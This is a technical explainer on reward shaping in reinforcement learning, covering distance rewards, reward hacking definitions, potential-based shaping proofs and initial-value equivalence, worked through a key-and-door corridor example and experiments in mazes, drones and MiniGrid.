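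However, looping is not always a mistake. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents trained with PPO with short programs written by a computer search. In the game ButtonCats, the PPO agent learned to circle a button and press it rapidly. It scored 157, while the best program scored 24. The search also found programs that circled the button, but the language they were written in did not let them press it as often. In Chase, a PPO agent learned to collide with its target several times in quick succession and scored 35 against 8. The paper reports both PPO results as high scores, not as failures.

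The ButtonCheese game illustrates the difference between good loops and bad ones. Pressing a button makes pieces of cheese appear, and the score comes from collecting them. One successful program circles the button, pressing it repeatedly until there is plenty of cheese, and then collects it all. This saves the time of walking back and forth for each piece. If the designers had added a bonus for every press, the best policy might never have left the button. The circling would look the same in both cases, so a designer has to check whether it increases the task reward.

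### Bonuses that pay only once

The designer can reward each milestone only once per episode, for example when the agent first picks up the key, so that the agent cannot collect the bonus again by waiting or circling. In the corridor, a one-time bonus of any size for the key leaves the best policy unchanged, because every winning route includes the pick-up and the agent has nothing left to do afterwards except finish.

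The program has to record which milestones the agent has reached. In the corridor, having the key serves as that record, since the agent can't put it down. If it could, a bonus for every pick-up would reward the agent for dropping the key and picking it up again. The agent also needs to know which bonuses it has collected, because otherwise two situations that look identical to it would give different rewards.

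The designer can also reward a step only if it brings the agent nearer to its current target than at any earlier point in the episode. Stepping back and forth then gives no bonus after the first time. For any one target, the total bonus cannot exceed c times the starting distance divided by D. In the corridor, this limit is 0.04 for the key and 0.1 for the goal.

But a milestone bonus can still pay for a needless detour. Suppose that in some levels of the corridor game the door is already open. From cell 4, the agent can walk straight to the goal in 6 steps, for a return of 0.99⁵ = 0.951. Fetching the key first takes 14 steps and reduces the return from the task reward to 0.878. A one-time bonus of m for the key arrives on the fourth step and adds 0.99³m = 0.970m. The detour is therefore worthwhile if

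0.878 + 0.970m > 0.951, or m > 0.076.

A bonus of 0.1 would thus send the agent eight steps out of its way for a key it doesn't need. The agent would still win every time, so its success rate would not reveal the problem, though the length of its episodes would. The designer could avoid the detour by making the bonus smaller than the detour costs, or by paying it only in levels with a locked door. (An agent can also go after needless keys when no reward pays for them in the new level, having learned in training to treat the means as an end, which is a different fault.)

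### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a general definition that covers all these cases. They compare a true reward with a proxy, which here is the task reward plus the distance reward. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

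J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. In the corridor, with a closeness bonus of weight 0.1, switching from finishing to waiting beside the key raises the proxy return from 1.5 to 9.0 and lowers the true return from 0.88 to 0, both measured from the start.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning only the attic gets a higher proxy return but a lower true return than cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen's true reward is not large enough to outweigh that of either other room.

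This works only if the robot makes the same choice every day. Suppose one policy is to clean only the attic every day, and another is to clean the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, chosen at random. The first has a proxy return and a true return of 1 per day. The second has a lower proxy return, 0.9, but a higher true return, 1.9, so the pair is hackable once random choices are allowed.

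Their main theorem generalises this. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same average return. Suppose the set contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. Then two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically. The theorem still applies when bad policies are excluded, because the set of policies within a small margin of the optimum also contains an open set. So does the set of policies that are almost, but not fully, deterministic.

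A policy's average return is a sum over all states and actions. Each term is the reward for taking that action in that state, multiplied by how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. We can therefore treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. Points with the same true return lie on a flat surface, as do points with the same proxy return. If the two surfaces through a point are different, they cross there, and between them is a wedge where the proxy return is higher than at that point and the true return is lower. An open set of policies containing that point always includes some policy in the wedge.

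### What the theorem means for distance rewards

A distance reward is hackable if it changes the ranking of any policies, unless it makes all policies equally good. Potential-based shaping is not hackable because it leaves the whole ranking unchanged. Reducing the distance reward's weight does not preserve the whole ranking, even when the best policy stays the same.

In the corridor, a closeness bonus of weight 0.01 is small enough that finishing is still the best policy. But imperfect policies can be ranked wrongly. An agent that has a 1% chance of leaving the start at each step, and plays perfectly once it leaves, eventually wins every game. Its true return is 0.44 and its proxy return is 0.77. An agent that waits beside the key forever never wins, but its proxy return is 0.90. An agent in training usually has an imperfect policy, and if it has the first one, a change that increases its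 proxy return can lead to a policy that never wins.

However, designers may not need to consider every policy. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any finite set of policies allows unhackable pairs of rewards that are nontrivial and rank the policies differently, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. The deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, form a finite set in a game with finitely many states and actions.

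In the corridor, for example, a deterministic policy either wins in 14 steps or never wins. When the closeness bonus has a weight of 0.01, the winning policies have a proxy return of 0.94, and no other deterministic policy exceeds 0.90. The bonus is therefore unhackable on this set of policies, although it still guides the agent toward the goal.

Skalse doubts that this exception is very useful. In a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, he explains that it works essentially because a very small change to a reward leaves the order of a finite number of policies almost intact. The corridor example does depend on a small weight. A small bonus can still speed up learning, so the exception has some use if the designer cares only about the deterministic policy that remains after training. During training, however, an agent that explores at random is outside the finite set,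 and PPO works by gradually adjusting action probabilities.

The theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and suggest weighting each pair by how likely training is to encounter it. They cite experiments by Pan and others in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some published cases, the true return first rose with the proxy return and then suddenly collapsed, so early success is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

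By that standard, the closeness bonus of weight 0.1 is a bad risk. The shortest route to the key passes through cell 1, and the bonus rises with every step along the way. An agent on that route only has to stop one step early to end up waiting beside the key.

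## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The closeness bonus pays the agent again at every step for being near its target. Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to pay for changes instead. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher the nearer the state is to success. A move from s to s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

so the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. The potential can be any function of the state, including a bad guess or a function computed from demonstrations. It must be bounded if episodes can go on forever, and zero in any state that ends the game. With γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy ends the game eventually.

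### The proof

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted total of the shaping reward is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every potential on the way, and only the two ends remain. If G is the return from the task reward and G′ the return with shaping, then

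G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term vanishes if the last state has a potential of zero. It also vanishes if the episode never ends, because γᴺ approaches zero. That leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

A second proof uses the action values. The optimal ones satisfy

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

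Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) on the right and subtract it again inside the maximum:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This equation has the same form as the one for the original game, with r + F as the reward and Q\* − Φ as the action values. The action values in the shaped game are therefore Q′ = Q\* − Φ. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it doesn't change which action has the highest value.

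Klassen notes that the identity also holds for any fixed policy, whose value in the shaped game is V − Φ. So shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, and a policy that falls 0.01 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.01 short of the best task return. The first proof applies to each episode separately, so it also covers agents that see only part of the map, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*.

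### Why other forms need more knowledge

Conversely, if F does not have the potential form, adding it changes the best policy in at least one game. Ng, Harada and Russell state this result on the condition that the designer makes no further assumptions about the game.

The progress bonus that ignores retreats shows why. It gives 0.01 for a step forward. An agent in cell 4 can wait for two steps, or it can step left and then back right. Both routes end in cell 4, but waiting gets no bonus and stepping gets 0.01. If the task itself gives a total of 0.005 for waiting both steps, the agent should wait, but with the bonus it gets more reward by stepping back and forth. A potential-based reward avoids this problem because any two routes of the same length between the same two states get the same shaping total.

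Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) asked in *Calculus on MDPs* whether partial knowledge of the game would make other forms safe. Suppose the designer knows that the agent cannot make certain moves, such as jumping across a grid. The potential form is still the only one that is safe for every task reward, as long as the agent can have separate actions for reaching different next states. The corridor meets that condition, so even a designer who knows exactly how every move works there also needs to know something about the task reward before using another form.

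Designers often know how the game works. For example, the one-time bonus for picking up the key does not have the potential form, but it leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged as long as the door is always locked.

The agent can also gather some of this knowledge as it trains. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, use the agent's estimates of the value of the task reward and of the bonus. Their method alters the bonus only where it would otherwise change which action is best. With exact estimates, this preserves the optimal policies even though the total bonus depends on the agent's actions, a dependence the potential form does not allow. The estimates are only approximate during training, so the protection is weaker in practice.

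### Two potentials for the corridor

The obvious potential for the corridor is minus the normalised distance to the current target, Φ = −d/10. Call this the distance potential. An alternative, the route potential, uses the length of the whole remaining route: Φ = −(steps remaining)/14. Both are zero at the goal. They give these shaping rewards:

| Move | Distance potential | Route potential |
|---|---|---|
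| Left from the start | 0.103 | 0.081 |
| Stay at the start | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Right from the start | −0.095 | −0.061 |
| Pick up the key | −0.890 | 0.079 |
| First step towards the goal | 0.109 | 0.078 |
| Last step, into the goal | 0.100 | 0.071 |

With the distance potential, picking up the key adds −0.89 to the reward, because the distance jumps and the potential falls from −0.1 to −1, and 0.99 × (−1) + 0.1 = −0.89. The best policy is still to fetch the key and finish, since the theorem holds for any potential. But an agent in cell 1 has to look eleven steps ahead to see this, just as with the unrepaired signed bonus.

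The route potential rises at every correct step, including the pick-up, so the agent gets the right advice one step ahead everywhere.

Waiting no longer earns more than finishing. An agent that waits at the start forever, where the potential is −1, earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. An agent that finishes collects larger shaping rewards over 14 steps, but their discounted total is also 1, which matches the formula −Φ(s₀). The total is the same for an agent that walks to cell 1 and waits beside the key, which was the best policy under the closeness bonus. With the task reward included, finishing is worth 1.88 and either kind of waiting is worth 1. The difference is 0.88, the same as without shaping.

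### The grid and the flags

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on an empty square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent received −1 per step, without discounting. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction.

They chose the potential by estimating the value of each state. Setting Φ = V\* would make the optimal value of every state in the shaped game zero, and learning would be easy. In the corridor, for instance, each correct move would then earn exactly 0 and each mistake would cost something. A designer doesn't know V\*, but can guess it. An agent that tries to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so the researchers used

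Φ₀ = −(rows plus columns to the goal)/0.8.

For a state 10 cells from the goal, this gives an estimate of 12.5 more steps. A second test used half of Φ₀, which is wrong by a factor of two. Agents learned faster with either potential than without shaping.

Another experiment is closer to the key and door. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal, and the state recorded which flags it already had. Here the potential was

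Φ₀ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal and n is the number of flags collected. The formula treats the task as five equal stages and assumes that the agent is on average halfway through its current one. The potential is −0.9t at first and rises by 0.2t with each flag. It contains no information about where the flags are, only that they count as progress in that order. This was enough to speed up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate also helped.

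The corridor has two stages, so the same recipe gives a potential of −0.75 without the key and −0.25 with it, when the whole task is scaled to count as 1. Picking up the key then earns 0.99 × (−0.25) + 0.75 = 0.50, much more than the one-time bonus of 0.1 that sent the agent on a needless detour when the door was already open. But the potential-based version doesn't cause the detour, because an agent that walks straight through the open door without the key gets the same discounted shaping total as one that fetches the key first. The agent without the key earns 0.75 on its last step, when the potential rises from −0.75 to 0.

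### Endings and time limits

The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of the game is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step away. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first goal and 1,000γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.10. Setting the potential to zero at both goals fixes this. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward to zero on the final step instead, but that doesn't work because different potentials one step before the two goals can cause the same error.

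Episodes can also end by running out of time, and the sources differ on the potential of the final state. Grześ requires it to be zero for that episode only, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged. Both can be right, depending on what the time limit means. If the limit is part of the game, the agent earns nothing afterwards and the potential has to be zero. If it is only a convenience of training, the learning algorithm should add its estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards, and the final state should keep its usual potential.

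Suppose the corridor game's rules include a 50-step limit, and the designer forgets to set the potential to zero when time runs out. With the route potential, an agent that waits at the start until then collects 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39 in shaping, while one that ends beside the goal collects 0.96. The error therefore rewards the agent for ending close to the goal. The effect shrinks as the limit grows. Khabibullaev and Dandekar allow 324 steps, after which the leftover potential is at most 4% of the largest potential.

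### The discount factor and changing potentials

The γ in F must equal the agent's own discount factor. If the designer leaves it out, F becomes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the signed progress bonus. With the route potential, the agent then earns 0.0714 for a step left from the start and loses 0.0714 for stepping back. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted by one per cent, and each round trip gains about 0.0007. This is harmless in the corridor, where winning is worth far more. With γ included, a round trip gains nothing over standing still for two steps.

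The potential may change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the program uses the potential each state had at the moment the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The sum then still cancels, since each move subtracts the same number that the previous move added. A program that recalculated the old state's potential with the newest version of Φ would break the cancellation.

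Devlin and Kudenko made the potential random to show how much change an agent can tolerate. Their agent had to get through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a cell, the program drew a new potential between 0 and 50. In another version, it drew a number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which on average rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Agents learned more slowly with either potential than without shaping, but they all found the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes. This is a clear counterexample to Laud's view that the shaping must converge before the agent can.

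*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep refining a learned potential during training without changing the best policy. The result doesn't establish how quickly a potential can change before it disrupts learning, which Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved.

### A small payment at every step

The shaping reward has two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

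The bracketed term measures progress. The other term depends only on where the agent ends up, and it is positive wherever the potential is negative, because γ − 1 is negative. With the route potential, the agent earns 0.01 for each step it waits at the start and 0.014 for each step it waits in cell 9 without the key, the state furthest from success.

These payments don't affect the discounted return, but they distort undiscounted totals, which designers often plot to follow training. An agent that stands at the start for 324 steps gets a total of 3.24, while one that plays perfectly gets 2.07, of which 1 is the task reward. The worst episodes therefore look better than the best ones on such a plot, so plotting the task reward alone is safer.

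A negative potential causes a worse problem where the agent can die. A fatal state ends the game, so its potential must be zero, and a step into it from s earns F = −Φ(s), which is positive. Suppose falling into a pit next to the start of the corridor ends the game with a task reward of 0. With the route potential, the fall earns 1 at once, while the best ordinary step earns 0.081. Falling is still not the best policy, because its total of 1 is no more than the agent would get by waiting, and finishing is worth 1.88. But an agent that has never finished has not learned this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would cause more deaths early in training, and in their tests a straight-line distance potential more than doubled them.

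### Shaping as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a Q-learning agent can get the benefit of potential-based shaping from its initial estimates instead of a shaping reward. Suppose one agent starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward, while another starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both have the same experiences, their estimates will always change by the same amounts.

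The proof goes one correction at a time. Suppose the changes have been equal so far, and write Q for the current estimates of the shaped agent. After its next move, it corrects Q(s, a) in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other agent's estimates are Q + Φ, so its error is

r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The two expressions are equal, so the next change is equal too. The agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so the agents behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all such agents do.

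In the corridor, using the route potential is equivalent to starting every estimate at −(steps remaining)/14. When an unshaped agent with these starting estimates takes its first step left from the start, its old estimate is −1 and the new value is 0.99 × (−13/14) = −0.919. The error is 0.081, which equals the shaping reward in the table.

For estimates stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends initializing them with the potential instead of shaping the reward. Shaping is still useful with a neural network, whose starting estimates are harder to set. Devlin and Kudenko proved that when the potential changes during learning, shaping also has effects that no initial table can reproduce, since it is set before those changes.

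The equivalence also explains why a potential that leaves the best policy unchanged can still slow learning. If the starting estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the game to find the goal, because whatever it tries first looks better than everything it hasn't tried. If the estimates are too high, it tries everything, which takes only polynomial time in a game without chance. The route potential corresponds to starting estimates that are too low, between −1.36 and 0, when the true values are all between 0.83 and 1.

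### Adding a constant to the potential

This pessimism can trap an agent in the corridor. A Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1, all estimates at 0 and the route potential might first try staying in cell 4. It earns 0.01, which raises its estimate for staying above the other two, so it stays again. After nine such steps the estimate is 0.0090. If a random exploratory move then takes it left, the estimate for left becomes 0.0081, which is still lower, so the agent stays the next time it is in cell 4. It will escape after enough exploration, but the shaping delays this.

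Adding 1 to the potential of every state except the goal removes the trap at the start. Staying there now earns 0, a step left earns 0.071 and a step right loses 0.071. Falling into the pit beside the start also earns 0 instead of 1. However, the total reward for the winning step drops from 1.07 to 0.07, because the potential beside the goal is now 0.93 and the agent loses it on that step.

Müller and Kudenko worked out the right constant in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Let q be the starting estimate for every action and r₀ the task reward on an ordinary step. The first try of an action raises its estimate if

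r₀ + F > (1 − γ)q

and lowers it if the left side is smaller. Steps forward should therefore be above this threshold, and steps back should be below it. For a potential that runs from 0 to 1, the authors add an amount b to the shaping reward on every step that doesn't end the game, with

b = (1 − γ)q − r₀.

The designer does this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state that doesn't end the game.

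In their experiments, this constant strongly affected learning. On a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential, Φ = V\*, agents with starting estimates of 1 or −1 still hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. Agents with starting estimates of 0 learned quickly but took a long time to settle, because in each state the correct action and the untried actions had the same estimate. Moving the starting value just 0.01 away from zero solved this.

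They then used a potential based on distance, with three starting estimates (−1, 0 and 1) and various values of the constant b. When the task rewarded only reaching the goal, agents learned the route within 250,000 steps only if b matched the formula. When the task instead gave a reward of −1 per step, again only the values from the formula worked, but they did so unreliably. With γ = 0.95 and estimates of 0, the formula lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 20. When an episode ran out of time, the potential jumped to zero, which gave the agent a large positive reward, and some agents kept returning to the place where their time had run out before.

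The constant b also mattered with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill, the agent gets a reward of -1 for each step, and the formula gives b of about 1. Of the values tested, the agent solved the task reliably only with b set to 0 or 1, and it did best with 1. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it balances a pole, shaping with any b of zero or less worked better than training without shaping, but any positive b ruined performance.

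Long routes create another problem that adding a constant to the potential cannot solve. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of minus the normalised route length, a step away from the goal earns a positive reward whenever the agent is more than 99 steps from it, however the designer normalises the distance. At that range, the small reward for being far away exceeds the penalty for moving back. Raising the potential until it is positive causes the opposite problem. On a route of 1,000 steps with a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1, correct steps start to earn a negative reward after about a tenth of the way. Steps forward still earn more than steps back, but an agent that compares them with untried actions can be misled.

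Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially, so each step forward multiplies it by a fixed factor. If that factor is larger than 1/γ, every step forward earns a positive reward. Their potential grows by a factor of 32 over the whole range of distances. With γ = 0.99, that would keep the reward for each step forward positive on a route of up to 344 steps.

### Speed, safety and imperfect agents

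The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by drawing exploration towards unproductive states, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out. Converting a reward into a form that preserves the best policy can also make it less useful. Forbes and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with an exploration bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, their own method did better than the original bonus, but none of the earlier methods did, even though the original bonus has no such guarantee and is known to lead agents to take needless risks near the skulls. One of the earlier methods gives the bonus as usual and subtracts it all on the last step of the episode. In a long game this is a large penalty that the agent can hardly trace to anything it did, which may be why it learned so little.

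The guarantee also doesn't limit how often an agent dies while it learns. Changing the potential can't fully fix this, because every ending has a potential of zero. A step into lava and a step into the goal from the same cell therefore earn the same shaping reward, and only the task reward can make the agent prefer one to the other.

Finally, an agent whose training stops early may end up with a worse policy than it would have had without shaping. If we multiply the route potential by 100, finishing is worth 100.88 and waiting is worth 100. The gap is still 0.88 and the best policy is unchanged, but an agent that never wins a game now collects 99% of the best possible return. If its value estimates are off by 1%, it cannot reliably tell winning from waiting. Müller and Kudenko's conditions limit the scale for a related reason. With estimates that start at 0 and a reward of 1 for winning,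 the potential should stay between 0 and 1, so that the step into the goal still gives a positive reward and every other ending gives a negative one.

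## Walls, hazards and distances that point the wrong way

A distance reward can keep an agent from finding the best policy even when it doesn't change which policy is best. This usually happens when a wall stands between the agent and its target. The straight-line distance to the target falls as the agent walks up to the wall, but every route from there to the opening begins with steps that increase that distance.

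### The corridor bent into a U

Suppose we bend the corridor. Cells 0 to 4 form the bottom row, from left to right. Cell 5 sits above cell 4, and cells 6 to 10 run back along the top row from right to left. A wall fills the rest of the space between the rows. The key in cell 0 is now directly below the goal in cell 10, two cells away through the wall, but the walk between them still takes ten steps. An agent that has just picked up the key faces these distances to the goal:

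| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Grid (rows plus columns) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortest path | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

By both of the first two measures, the agent is no closer to the goal than it was at the start until it reaches cell 9, one step from the end.

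If the reward depends only on the straight-line distance at the end of the episode, cell 0 is a local optimum. Ending in any of cells 1 to 7 scores worse than ending in cell 0, beside the key, so an agent that changes its behaviour a little at a time is not rewarded for leaving.

Potential-based shaping has a subtler version of the problem. With Φ = −d/10 and straight-line distance, the first step to the right earns −0.021, while waiting in cell 0 earns 0.002. Over an endless episode both choices total 0.2, because an agent that waits in cell 1 earns slightly more per step than one that waits in cell 0. But it takes about 70 steps to make up even half of the initial loss, so an agent that judges a move by the next few rewards will rate waiting higher. In Laud's terms, the reward horizon of this leg is 9 steps with the straight-line potential, 10 with no shaping and 1 with a shortest-path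 potential.

### What each distance needs

Straight-line and grid distance are quick to compute from the positions of the agent and the target alone, but they don't account for walls. On an open grid where the agent moves in four directions, grid distance equals the number of steps needed to reach the target. Straight-line distance underestimates diagonal trips, giving 14.1 instead of 20 steps between opposite corners of an 11-by-11 room, but it still falls with every correct step.

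Computing shortest-path distance requires a map that shows which doors are open. The standard method on a grid is breadth-first search. The program gives the target a distance of 0, its free neighbours 1, their unvisited neighbours 2, and so on until it has reached every cell. It handles each cell once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the map, and a single search gives the distance to the target from every cell. The program can store the result and reuse it if the layout never changes, but it has to search again whenever the game draws a new map for an episode. In a key-and-door game, it should search over states rather than cells, so that the result is the length of the whole remaining route.

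Dijkstra's algorithm handles maps where steps have different weights, and it gives the same answer as breadth-first search when all the weights are equal. For continuous space, *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) uses the Fast Marching Method, a continuous counterpart of Dijkstra's algorithm.

An agent can also measure distance on a map that it builds as it goes. In *ScanDreamer* (2026), a drone earns reward for reducing the shortest-path distance on its partial map. When the drone discovers a wall, the distance jumps and it loses reward on that step, so flying into a dead end and out again earns nothing overall.

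The choice of distance can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to fly through obstacles with a signed progress bonus. They used the map only to compute the reward during training, and tested the drones in unfamiliar scenes with 400 flights at each speed. At 3 metres per second, the drones succeeded on 52% of flights with straight-line distance and 62% with shortest-path distance. The figures were 35% and 68% at 5 metres per second, 21% and 56% at 7, and 0% and 44% at 9.

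A shortest path can pass dangerously close to obstacles. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for approaching obstacles too fast, success at 5 metres per second rose from 68% to 94%, but success fell slightly at the two highest speeds. The Fast Marching planner instead computes distance as if the drone travelled more slowly near obstacles, so a path close to a wall counts as longer than a path of the same length in the open.

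### Two early failures

Researchers had run into misleading distances well before these drone experiments. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to slide a ring down a peg and to work a key into a lock. They rewarded only success, but started the arm close to the finished position and moved the starting points further away as it learned. When they added a penalty for distance from the finished position, performance hardly changed on the ring task but got considerably worse on the key task.

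Their explanation is that the arm didn't need the penalty when it started nearby, and that from further away the penalty led it to a local optimum. The key has to turn 90 degrees, move forward and turn back, so parts of the correct movement probably increase the distance, as walking around a wall does. The ring result is harder to explain. The paper's introduction uses the ring as its example of a misleading distance, because the arm can get very close to the goal by leaving the ring beside the peg. Evidently, a designer can't predict the harm just by noticing that the route contains a detour.

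In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied a maze of 10 by 10 squares with exactly one route between any two of them. The agent knew its own coordinates and those of the goal, but couldn't see the walls. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps. At the end, the agent received 1 if it had reached the goal, and otherwise minus its straight-line distance from the goal. Reaching the goal is the best policy under this reward, since nothing else scores above 0. Yet PPO agents trained on it never reached the goal in five runs. They learned to go to a corridor at the top of the maze, which was near the goal but didn't lead to it.

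Removing the distance reward did little to solve the problem. Agents with only the sparse reward and a bonus for surprising experiences found the goal in one run out of five. So did agents that used hindsight experience replay, a method that learns from failures by treating the place the agent reached as the goal.

Trott and colleagues also found a local optimum in a task without walls. The agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of lights, all off at first, and had to switch some on to match a pattern. The distance was the number of lights in the wrong state. A correct switch always reduces this number, but an agent that switches lights at random usually increases it. The agents soon learned not to touch the switches and made no progress after that.

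### Sibling Rivalry

Trott and colleagues' remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, uses pairs of attempts to discover where the agent is getting stuck. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays two episodes with the same policy, starting point and goal.
2. The program records where each episode ended. Each end point becomes the *anti-goal* of the other episode, a place to stay away from.
3. An episode that reached the goal scores 1. Any other episode scores min(0, −d + a), where d is the distance from its end point to the goal and a is the distance to its anti-goal.
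4. The learning algorithm always trains on the episode that ended further from the goal. It trains on the closer one only if that episode reached the goal or if the two ended within a set distance ε of each other.

Suppose one of the two episodes in the bent corridor ends in cell 0, against the wall. The other episode scores −2.0 if it also ends in cell 0, −1.2 in cell 1, −0.8 in cell 2, −0.6 in cell 3, −0.5 in cell 4 and 0 anywhere from cell 5 to cell 9. The score now rises along the first half of the correct route, where straight-line distance alone would have made it fall.

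Leaving the closer episode out of training also matters. If the second episode ends in cell 4, the first one scores 0 because it ended far from its sibling, and training on it would pull the agent back to the wall.

With Sibling Rivalry, PPO agents found the maze's goal in all five runs. They also solved the lights task and a U-shaped maze in which they controlled a simulated four-legged robot. As an agent improves, both episodes of a pair tend to reach the goal and score 1, so the reward gradually turns back into the sparse reward.

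The method needs no map, but it discards part of the agent's experience and depends on the choice of ε. In the 10-by-10 maze, agents with a small ε explored too much and made slow progress, while those with a large ε went back to the corridor at the top. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every position was further from the goal than the wall was, only a narrow range of ε values worked well. The method seems less sensitive to how the episodes are paired. When Trott and colleagues let the two episodes start from different places, agents learned the maze faster and the lights task about equally fast.

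### The MiniGrid study of November 2026

Sibling Rivalry corrects a distance reward that creates local optima in the return itself. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it was unclear how much the choice of distance would matter with this kind of shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found no earlier study that compared straight-line and shortest-path distance in the exact potential-based form, with the same algorithm and an agent that sees only part of the map. They ran one and registered their conditions, measures and tests in advance, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

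The experiments used two MiniGrid games on a 9-by-9 grid, with the agent and the goal in opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening divides the grid. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. An episode lasts at most 324 steps, and the agent earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less if it takes longer.

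Each agent saw a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells and had no memory. All agents used PPO with the same settings and trained for 3 million steps. Each of the 16 combinations of game, view and reward was run with 10 random seeds, for 160 runs in total. Each potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start.

The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over the whole of training. An agent that succeeded from the outset would score 1. These are the averages for the main conditions:

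| Reward | SimpleCrossing, 7×7 view | SimpleCrossing, 5×5 view | LavaCrossing, 7×7 view | LavaCrossing, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Progress bonus, retreats ignored | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

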